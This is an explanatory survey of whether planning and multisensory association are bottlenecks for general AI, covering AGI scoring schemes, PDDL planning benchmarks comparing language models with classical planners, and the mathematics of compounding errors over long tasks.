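# Planning and combining the senses as bottlenecks for general AI: what current systems lack and how researchers test for it

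## What the two abilities are and why they are called missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people in every kind of mental work. Researchers disagree about how far off it is, and they often argue the point by listing things that current systems cannot do. Many of these lists include planning and multisensory association. Planning means choosing, before or while acting, a sequence of actions expected to lead from the present situation to a goal. Multisensory association means linking the signals that different senses receive from the same object or event and drawing one conclusion from them.

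The complaint predates current systems. In a 2017 Japanese paper, *Autonomy and Multimodality for Constructing Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurihara, Takaya and colleagues named autonomy and the handling of several kinds of input as the key factors in building AGI. Agrawal, Tan and Rathore (2023) called perception "the bottleneck to intelligence", arguing that all other cognitive functions in the brain build on sensory signals.

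Most of the systems now in dispute descend from the language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model run in a loop, so that it acts through tools such as a web browser, receives the results and acts again. A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound or touch, and an omni-modal model is a single model that takes in text, images or video, and sound. The date and the model matter with every result, because a conclusion about the language models of 2023 may be quite wrong about a reasoning model from two years later.

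### Planning and its parts

Suppose a cook wants to serve rice and fried fish at seven, both hot. The cook knows the goal, the present state (dry rice, raw fish, two free burners) and the possible actions, and can predict their effects: rice takes twenty minutes and fish takes six. Before lighting the stove, the cook considers frying the fish first, realizes it would be cold by the time the rice is done, and considers starting the rice first instead.

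*Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020), a survey of engineering and brain research, divides planning in much the same way. A planner needs representations of the current situation, the goal, the available actions and their results. It also needs a way to evaluate those results, a way to search for a path to the goal, and enough working memory to recall which paths have already failed. Arakawa also requires the sequence of actions to exist before the action starts, so trying things in the world until one works is trial and error rather than planning.

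T(s, a) is the state that follows when someone takes action a in state s. A plan from the starting state s₀ is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for which s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂) and so on, and the last state, sₙ, meets the goal. Checking a plan is easy if T is known, but finding one is hard because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at every step, there are a million six-step lists and a trillion twelve-step ones.

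People narrow the search for a plan by setting subgoals. The General Problem Solver, a classic AI program, did the same by looking for differences between the current state and the goal, then for actions that would remove them. Programs of this kind, called classical planners, search a formally described problem for a valid plan without learning from text.

Execution, the ability to carry out a known plan or rule correctly, is separate from planning. Psychologists often test planning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Arakawa objects that a fixed procedure solves the puzzle without any search. A player who knows the procedure but makes a mistake on move 300 has failed at execution, and quite possibly at state tracking, which is keeping a correct record of how each action has changed the situation.

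The word "horizon" can also mislead. It means how far ahead a task reaches, which can be measured in steps or in the time a skilled person needs. A task of a thousand disc moves has a long horizon in steps, but a practised player could finish it in perhaps half an hour.

### Multisensory association and its parts

Once the fish is in the pan, the cook has to combine information from several senses. The cook first has to match each signal to its source. A hiss that begins when the fish meets the oil comes from the fish, while a hiss from the other burner ten minutes later is the rice boiling over. Then the cook has to weigh the signals. When steam hides the pan, the sizzle and the resistance under the spatula are better guides than sight, but when the extractor fan is roaring, colour is a better guide than sound. Knowledge also transfers from one sense to another, so a cook who has only ever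 seen the new whisk can still find it by touch at the back of a drawer.

Having several senses is not enough for any of this. A system might transcribe speech and label photographs very well but never connect a voice with a face.

In the kitchen, the two abilities depend on each other. A plan starts from an estimate of the present state, which comes from the cook's eyes, ears and hands. A cook who mistakes the hiss of the rice for that of the fish will turn down the wrong burner, even if the plan is good. Prediction also helps perception, because a cook who expects the fish to brown after three minutes knows when to look and what to look for.

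### What "bottleneck" can mean

Calling an ability a bottleneck may mean that no system counts as general without it, whatever else the system can do. It may also mean that the ability is the weakest part and limits the performance of the whole system, or that progress on it determines when the whole system will be ready. Writers on AGI switch between these meanings, which give different results as soon as one puts in numbers.

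Suppose a system has ten abilities, nine at 90% of the human level and one at 10%. If every ability is necessary and the pass mark for each is 50%, the system fails, however much the other nine improve. How far the weak ability lowers an overall score depends on how the scores are combined. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. The minimum is simply the lowest score.

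| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | about 72% | 10% |
| The weak ability rises to 20% | 83% | about 77% | 20% |
| One strong ability rises to 100% instead | 83% | about 73% | 10% |

If the overall score is the arithmetic mean of the ability scores, a ten-point gain in any ability raises it by the same amount. If it is the geometric mean, a ten-point gain in the weak ability raises it nearly seven times as much as the same gain in a strong one. If it is the minimum, only a gain in the weak ability raises it.

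A very low score is poor evidence that an ability will be the last to reach a target level, because abilities improve at different rates. Suppose the target is 95% on every ability. An ability at 10% that gains 40 points a year gets there in a little over two years, while one at 80% that gains 3 points a year takes five.

### The scores in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn a list of abilities into a number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency. Its list of abilities follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 would be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues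 weight the abilities equally because they don't commit to a view of which ones matter most in a machine. Tests of reasoning predict how well people do on other tests, but nobody has shown that the same must hold for AI. They scored two models using this system.

| Ability | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (part of reasoning) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Visual processing | 10 | 0 | 4 |
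| Auditory processing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross-modal working memory | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All abilities together | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The planning point requires at least 90% on each of two existing tests, one on everyday scheduling and one on stacking blocks. In a sample item, the task is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, including meeting a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities, so London must come in the middle, and the meeting means Bucharest must come last. The days fit if each travel day counts for both cities. Solving this takes only a little search.

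GPT-5 earned the one point for planning, so by this scoring the ability was not missing from the best-known model of 2025, at least over short horizons. One point is a strikingly small weight, since a system that could not plan at all could still score 99 out of 100.

GPT-5's results for sight and hearing look more uneven. It got two of the four points for perceiving images and video and two of the three for generating them. It got none for visual reasoning, which includes mental rotation and reading clock faces, or for scanning a complicated scene. Its 6 out of 10 for hearing came entirely from speech, with all four points for speech recognition and two of three for the quality of its own voice. It got none for telling speech sounds apart, rhythm or musical judgment.

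Only a few items require a model to combine modalities. Cross-modal working memory is worth two points, one for remembering which picture went with which word and one for the dual n-back test, in which the test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds and reports whenever the current item matches the one two steps earlier. Long-term memory includes two more points for associations such as a name for a voice, tested after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-5 scored zero on these. All these items mostly test memory for arbitrary pairs. Answering questions about a long film, which is worth a single point, is closer to the cook's problem of working out what happened in one event from the evidence of two senses.

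Hendrycks and colleagues left touch and motor skill out of their definition because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains, including touch and smell, that are in the human theory but not in this definition. A rival measure of generality in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of the total to a single sensory and motor score, so a system with full marks in everything else and none there would get 50%. The choice of whether to count sensory and motor skills as part of general intelligence can therefore change the result by half the scale.

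### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. They use the word "bottleneck" mainly for long-term memory storage, and they warn that the total score can mislead, since a system could score 90 while retaining nothing between sessions. Reynolds (2025) makes the same objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointing out that 90% on processing speed adds nine points to the total even if the system has no lasting memory.

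Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the ten scores. It uses the generalised mean,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. At p = 0, taken as a limit, it is the geometric mean, at p = −1 the harmonic mean, and as p falls without end it approaches the minimum. Fourati does not pick one value but averages the result over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% at p = 1 (a point above the published total) to 24% on the averaged measure, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

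This correction seems to go in the right direction, for the reason Reynolds gives, but the 24% figure deserves less trust. GPT-5 scores zero in memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with one hundredth of full marks would be just as defensible for scores this coarse, and would give about 39%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

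Almost all of the drop comes from memory. Planning barely affects even the geometric mean, because it is counted within the broader reasoning score. Removing GPT-5's planning point changes the mean by a fraction of a percentage point. Whether a formula detects a bottleneck depends on whether the ability has its own score. Fourati concedes that the weight on planning is low.

Systems can also work around a missing ability, which complicates the claim that the ability is strictly necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers using very long inputs in place of lasting memory, which they consider an inefficient workaround that hides the weakness. The same issue arises when a language model hands a scheduling problem to a classical planner, because the combined system can plan but the model alone perhaps cannot.

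### Who says what

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs. Reporting from a Paris conference in July, Dina (2026) wrote in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models useful but believes they will not lead to real intelligence. In Seoul in October, LeCun said that models learn from text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). As a remedy, he proposed world models, which learn to predict what follows from an action.

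*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 forum post by Bouchard, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Hierarchical planning means planning tasks that contain smaller tasks. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. According to Bouchard, learning from video is hard because a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas text comes in distinct units that a model can predict one at a time.

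Bouchard treats all six items as bottlenecks in the strictest sense, claiming that AGI is as far away as the time needed to solve every one. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. GPT-5's planning point, published a month earlier, is some evidence against this, although a three-city itinerary involves little nesting. Learning from video is also a different problem from multisensory association, since a system could learn a great deal from silent film.

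The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* rejects the plan of gluing modalities together and would start from a body that interacts with its surroundings.

By contrast, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI is already halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining distance needs only ordinary research and engineering. The article forecasts a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, later reaffirmed this forecast.

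David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would acquire perception, planning and other abilities without anyone building them in separately. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in a 2023 essay, claiming that the language models of that year were already AGI, despite their flaws.

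## Finding a valid plan: tests on formally described problems

Researchers who study planning prefer problems with explicit rules, because a program can check every answer. A travel itinerary is harder to use as a test, because a model trained on thousands of them can write a plausible one without doing any planning, and readers may disagree about whether it is any good. Builders of classical planners have collected problems with explicit rules for decades, so researchers can test language models on the same problems as the planners.

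### How PDDL describes a problem

Most of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between classical planners. A problem in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file lists the predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true or false) and the actions for a whole family of problems. The task file lists the objects in one problem, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

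The best-known domain is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block. A block on the table or on another block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another block. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
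  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The hand can take x off y only if x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding x, and y is clear. The lines with "not" list the facts that stop being true.

In mathematical terms, a state s is the set of all facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). The action is possible in s if s contains all of pre(a), and the next state is then

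T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In words, an action removes the facts it makes false, adds the facts it makes true and leaves the rest unchanged. This spells out the function T from the earlier definition of a plan.

A validator is a program that applies this rule to a proposed plan. The standard one is VAL. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) used a similar program, which checks that every line of the plan is a properly written action, that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and that the goal holds at the end. The plan doesn't have to match a reference plan, but it fails if it contains even one impossible action.

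### The Sussman anomaly

A three-block problem shows why planning is harder than it looks. Blocks A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Gerald Sussman described the problem in the early 1970s, when many planners split a goal into parts and achieved them one at a time.

Suppose the planner works on getting A onto B first. It moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it has to put B on C, but A is on B, so it must take A off again and undo the first part. If it works on getting B onto C first, it can do that in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a three-block tower. To free A, the planner must take B off C, which undoes the part it just achieved.

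The solution is to start on one part, leave it half done and finish the other part first.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C is on A; A and B are on the table |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
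| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B and B is on C |

These six PDDL actions amount to three moves, the fewest possible, because each of the three blocks has to be moved, either to a new final position or out of the way.

Modern planners handle this by searching through states, usually guided by an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. One old way to get such an estimate is to solve a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false, so a block that moves is in both its old place and its new one. This simplified problem is easy to solve. Debnath and colleagues found that, on small tasks with shortest plans of at most 12 actions, an estimate of this kind ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plan with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

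Putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld task that has a solution. In Sussman's problem, this procedure also gives the shortest plan. Arakawa's complaint that a fixed procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi without search therefore applies to Blocksworld too, at least when any valid plan is acceptable.

### The case that language models cannot plan

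The best-known tests of language models on such problems come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group's *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses problems from domains used in planning competitions, translated into plain English. Its core is 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. A later version of the paper added results for GPT-4, which solved 34.3% of these tasks.

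PlanBench also tests the parts of planning separately, and GPT-4's results suggest that it had trouble predicting the effects of actions as well as searching for a plan. When the prompt supplied a list of possible actions and asked only for the resulting state, GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. A system that can't reliably work out T(s, a), the state that follows from an action, will struggle to plan however well it searches.

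To test whether correct plans came from the stated rules or from what the model had read about blocks, Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced the names of objects, predicates and actions with misleading words or random strings. The renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, is the same problem for a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) collected results up to September 2024. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard tasks, but none solved even 5% of the renamed ones. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary from the strange names back to the normal ones raised its score only slightly, to 10%.

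The group concluded that these models retrieve plans that resemble ones in their training text. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also argues that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning, because it spends the same time on each piece of text it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. This argument seems right about a model that must answer at once. It is much weaker against a model that can write thousands of words before answering, since the total computing then grows with the text.

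They also suggested why other researchers had reported success. A model can list what usually goes into a wedding plan without producing steps that work together, and a reader who never carries out the plan may not notice the problem. The models of the time also couldn't reliably correct their mistakes by checking their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, the results got worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one.

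Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed pairing the model with outside checkers, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and a validator such as VAL tests it. If the plan fails, a controller puts the feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare "try again" or a list of every mistake. Other checkers can assess matters of taste, but only those that test correctness can block a plan. Any plan the loop produces is valid under the formal rules, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one.

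With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop raised GPT-4-era performance to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane. In Mystery Blocksworld, performance reached only about 10%. Even when a checker rejects bad plans, the model still has to propose a valid one.

### What o1 changed

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on the same 600 tasks. It solved 97.8% of them, 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% of a new set that used random strings as names, on which earlier models had scored zero. On longer tasks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 actions, its score fell to 23.6%. The group considered the improvement very large but stressed the cost, which was about $42 per hundred tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all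 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of tasks with normal names and 52% with random ones. Putting o1 models in a loop with a checker improved the results further.

Progress looked slower on a wider range of problems. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and early 2025 93 old competition problems in five domains. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%. The models did well on problems about stacking blocks and running lifts but badly on those about tending a bar and tidying a house. The problems had been public for years, so the models may have solved some of them from memory.

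### Models against the competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. The test has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench.

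Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the answers. The classical planners each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which won two of the competition's tracks, and LAMA, an older planner that many studies use for comparison.

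Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234 and DecStar 227. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. This level of performance is recent for language models. Among older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with random strings in place of every name. The columns headed "scrambled" show the results.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
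|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange towers | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, mind allergies | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect data with planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
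| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six domains combined, it trails 156 to 181. Childsnack and Spanner both involve repeating a simple pattern of actions. Spanner is also hard for many planners because each spanner works only once and the agent cannot walk back for another. An estimate that ignores the facts that actions make false leaves out these restrictions, which are what make the task difficult.

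The models do worst in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. They also solve fewer tasks than LAMA in Sokoban and Miconic. The Miconic result is odd because all three planners solved every task, and the basic method of picking up each passenger and dropping them at the right floor is obvious. But some Miconic plans have more than a thousand actions, so the models may have trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it.

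The models can produce very long plans. Several had over 200 actions, and GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729. That plan was at least a fifth longer than necessary, since LAMA solved every Miconic task in at most 1,438 actions.

A gap of 11 tasks is too small to show that the best model is better than the best planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with normal ones, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks. Scrambled names shouldn't make tasks easier, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks. The results suggest that the best model is about as good as a leading planner, which is still very far from being unable to plan.

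Language models need far more computing power than the planners. When the planners solve a task, they typically do so within seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 tokens (pieces of text) it was allowed for reasoning on a single scrambled task.

A validator such as VAL also remains useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and without a validator a user could not easily tell those answers from the correct ones. If the model tries again only when VAL rejects its plan, the number of solved tasks cannot fall.

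### Is it recall?

The original objection was that models retrieve plans they have seen. Memorized answers don't explain these results, because the tasks were new and the plans often ran to hundreds of actions. A more serious objection is that familiar names lead a model to a familiar method. The scrambled tasks test this, and results varied by model. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved tasks to none, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer.

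Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on the scrambled tasks and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition were keeping Gemini's scores up, scrambling should have lowered them more in the domains it didn't recognise. But it lost seven of 104 tasks in the recognised domains and seven of 141 in the others.

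This is good evidence, but it has one weakness. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface returns only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The summary might omit a domain that the model had identified.

GPT-5 seems more dependent on familiar names. The number of tasks it solved fell from 73 to 43 in the four domains that Gemini recognised, all common in planning research, and from 132 to 109 in the other four. There is no similar record of GPT-5's reasoning, but this is the pattern we would expect if names such as "unstack" helped it recall a standard approach.

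Debnath and colleagues separated the structure of a task from the meaning of its names more carefully. They took 40 small Blocksworld tasks and renamed a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the predicates and actions. The tasks were otherwise unchanged, including the length of the shortest plan. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the normal names and 40% when all of them were renamed. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible after the renaming.

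So the names themselves affect performance, at least for this model. The experiment is small, with solved tasks dropping from 27 to 16, and the model is two generations behind the ones that rival planners. I read it more as an explanation of the old Mystery results than as a description of current systems.

The strongest form of the objection is that the models recall general methods. Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld, for example, often follows the method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding. This counts as planning under the definition used here, since the model still has to work out a sequence of actions for a new task before acting, but it involves little search. Sokoban tests search better, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a single push into a corner can make the task impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion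 Maidu solved 22. Floortile has similar traps, since a robot cannot cross a tile after painting it. Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu on Floortile with normal names but worse with scrambled ones. These results indicate that the models can search to some extent, but the evidence that they can plan is weakest on tasks that require search.

### Knowing what is impossible

A good planner should also notice when no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 Blocksworld tasks. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as unsolvable, but for another 54 it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. When the tasks used random names, it also declared 11.5% of solvable ones impossible. A validator is little help here, because rejecting bad plans, however many, doesn't prove that no valid plan exists.

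Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that judging what is possible is a separate ability from judging single actions. They gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some asked whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others asked whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. In Sussman's problem, one such fact is that A is clear, because nobody can move A until then.

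A single score for planning ability didn't explain the answers well. The best account used two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with matching difficulties b₁ and b₂ for each question:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, a model that is weak in one ability cannot make up for it with the other. The first ability, which covers single actions, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, which covers what can and must happen, hardly moved. Even files for recording visited states and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use them properly.

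This would be a serious limit if it held for the best models, but the largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. The two-ability account also rests on at most 33 combinations of model and prompting method. These results are a good reason to test larger models on the same questions.

### Shortest plans

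Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding a shortest plan, known as optimal planning, is usually much harder, and they consider classical planners far better at it. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with Gemini 3 Pro.

They used large Blocksworld tasks in which each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate:

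C = 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) + 2(n − 1),

where n is the number of goal blocks and dᵢ is the number of blocks on top of the i-th one. Every block in the way costs two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every goal block except the bottom one costs two more. In their simplest task, the goal is to put one block on another, with seven blocks covering the first and three covering the second, so C = 2 × 10 + 2 = 22.

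In a series of 33 such tasks with more and taller towers, Gemini found shortest plans for 16, the longest with 536 actions. LAMA solved seven, six with a shortest plan. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none. When the researchers rewrote the tasks as abstract changes to a graph, with no mention of blocks, Gemini solved 14, including several it had originally failed. This is further evidence that Gemini was not simply recalling solutions.

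But the planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The formula also shows that these tasks are a special case. The towers don't interfere with each other, so clearing each goal block and moving it into place gives a shortest plan without search. Gemini used a steady rate of about 47 reasoning tokens per action, which is consistent with such a routine, whereas the effort of search usually grows disproportionately as problems get larger.

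The results changed when each tower held two goal blocks, which made the order of work matter, as in Sussman's problem. Gemini produced valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks, but only five of those plans were the shortest possible. With eight towers, LAMA found a shortest plan of 84 actions, while Gemini's plan took 110. This fits Corrêa and colleagues' view that classical planners are still the best tools for general optimal planning.

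### Time and quantities

Classical PDDL cannot represent how long actions take, such as twenty minutes to cook rice and six to cook fish, so it cannot describe the problem of serving both hot at seven. A later version, PDDL 2.1, adds durations and numerical quantities such as fuel or money. Corrêa and colleagues leave both temporal and numerical problems open.

The closest results come from *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that adds temporal constraints to planning tasks written in plain language. With one constraint, GPT-4.1, a model without extended reasoning, solved 16% of tasks in Blocksworld, 26% in BabyAI (a simple grid world), and none in Sokoban. With more than one constraint, none of the four models of this kind found a shortest plan for any task. These scores are a poor guide to how a recent reasoning model would do, because all four models are older than GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 also solved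 only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks.

Other researchers use the language model to describe the problem formally and a planner to solve it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a group of language-model agents turns a request into PDDL, repairs the syntax and checks the time constraints. An ordinary planner then finds the plan, and a model translates it into plain language.

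This keeps the planner's guarantees, but they apply only to the problem as written. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), which tests such translations on tasks with durations and quantities, warns that errors in the goals or numbers can significantly alter the problem. If the translation of the cook's request omits the condition that both dishes must be hot, the planner can return a valid plan that serves the fish cold.

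## Carrying out many steps without losing track

The long lift plans in the Miconic tasks suggested that a model can have a correct method and still lose track of which step it is on. A score for the final answer doesn't distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out with a mistake, and researchers have argued since 2025 about which of the two their tests were measuring.

### How small errors compound

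Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and its chance of getting through H steps is

P(success) = p^H.

To find the task length at which success falls to some level s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms. This gives H ln p = ln s, or

H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, H is the 50% horizon, counted in steps.

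| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

If a system's accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step test improves by less than one percentage point, but it can manage tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

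The formula treats every mistake as final, but many can be repaired. A cook who turns down the wrong burner may notice a minute later and turn it back up. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. In general, the error rate to use in the formula is e × (1 − r), where e is the share of steps with an error and r is the share of errors repaired.

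For this to work, the system has to recognise correct answers as well as catch mistakes, since "repairing" correct answers, as GPT-4 did with its graph colourings, makes the results worse. A wrong running total can be corrected at any time, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

### LeCun's argument against word-by-word generation

LeCun, then still at Meta, used the same formula against language models at a New York University seminar in September 2025, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. These models are autoregressive, which means they produce one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun stated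 on his slide that this assumes independent errors, and concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With a 1% error rate, a model would have an even chance of going wrong within 69 tokens, or roughly fifty words.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the argument's algebra and lists its three premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected. In a 2024 interview discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

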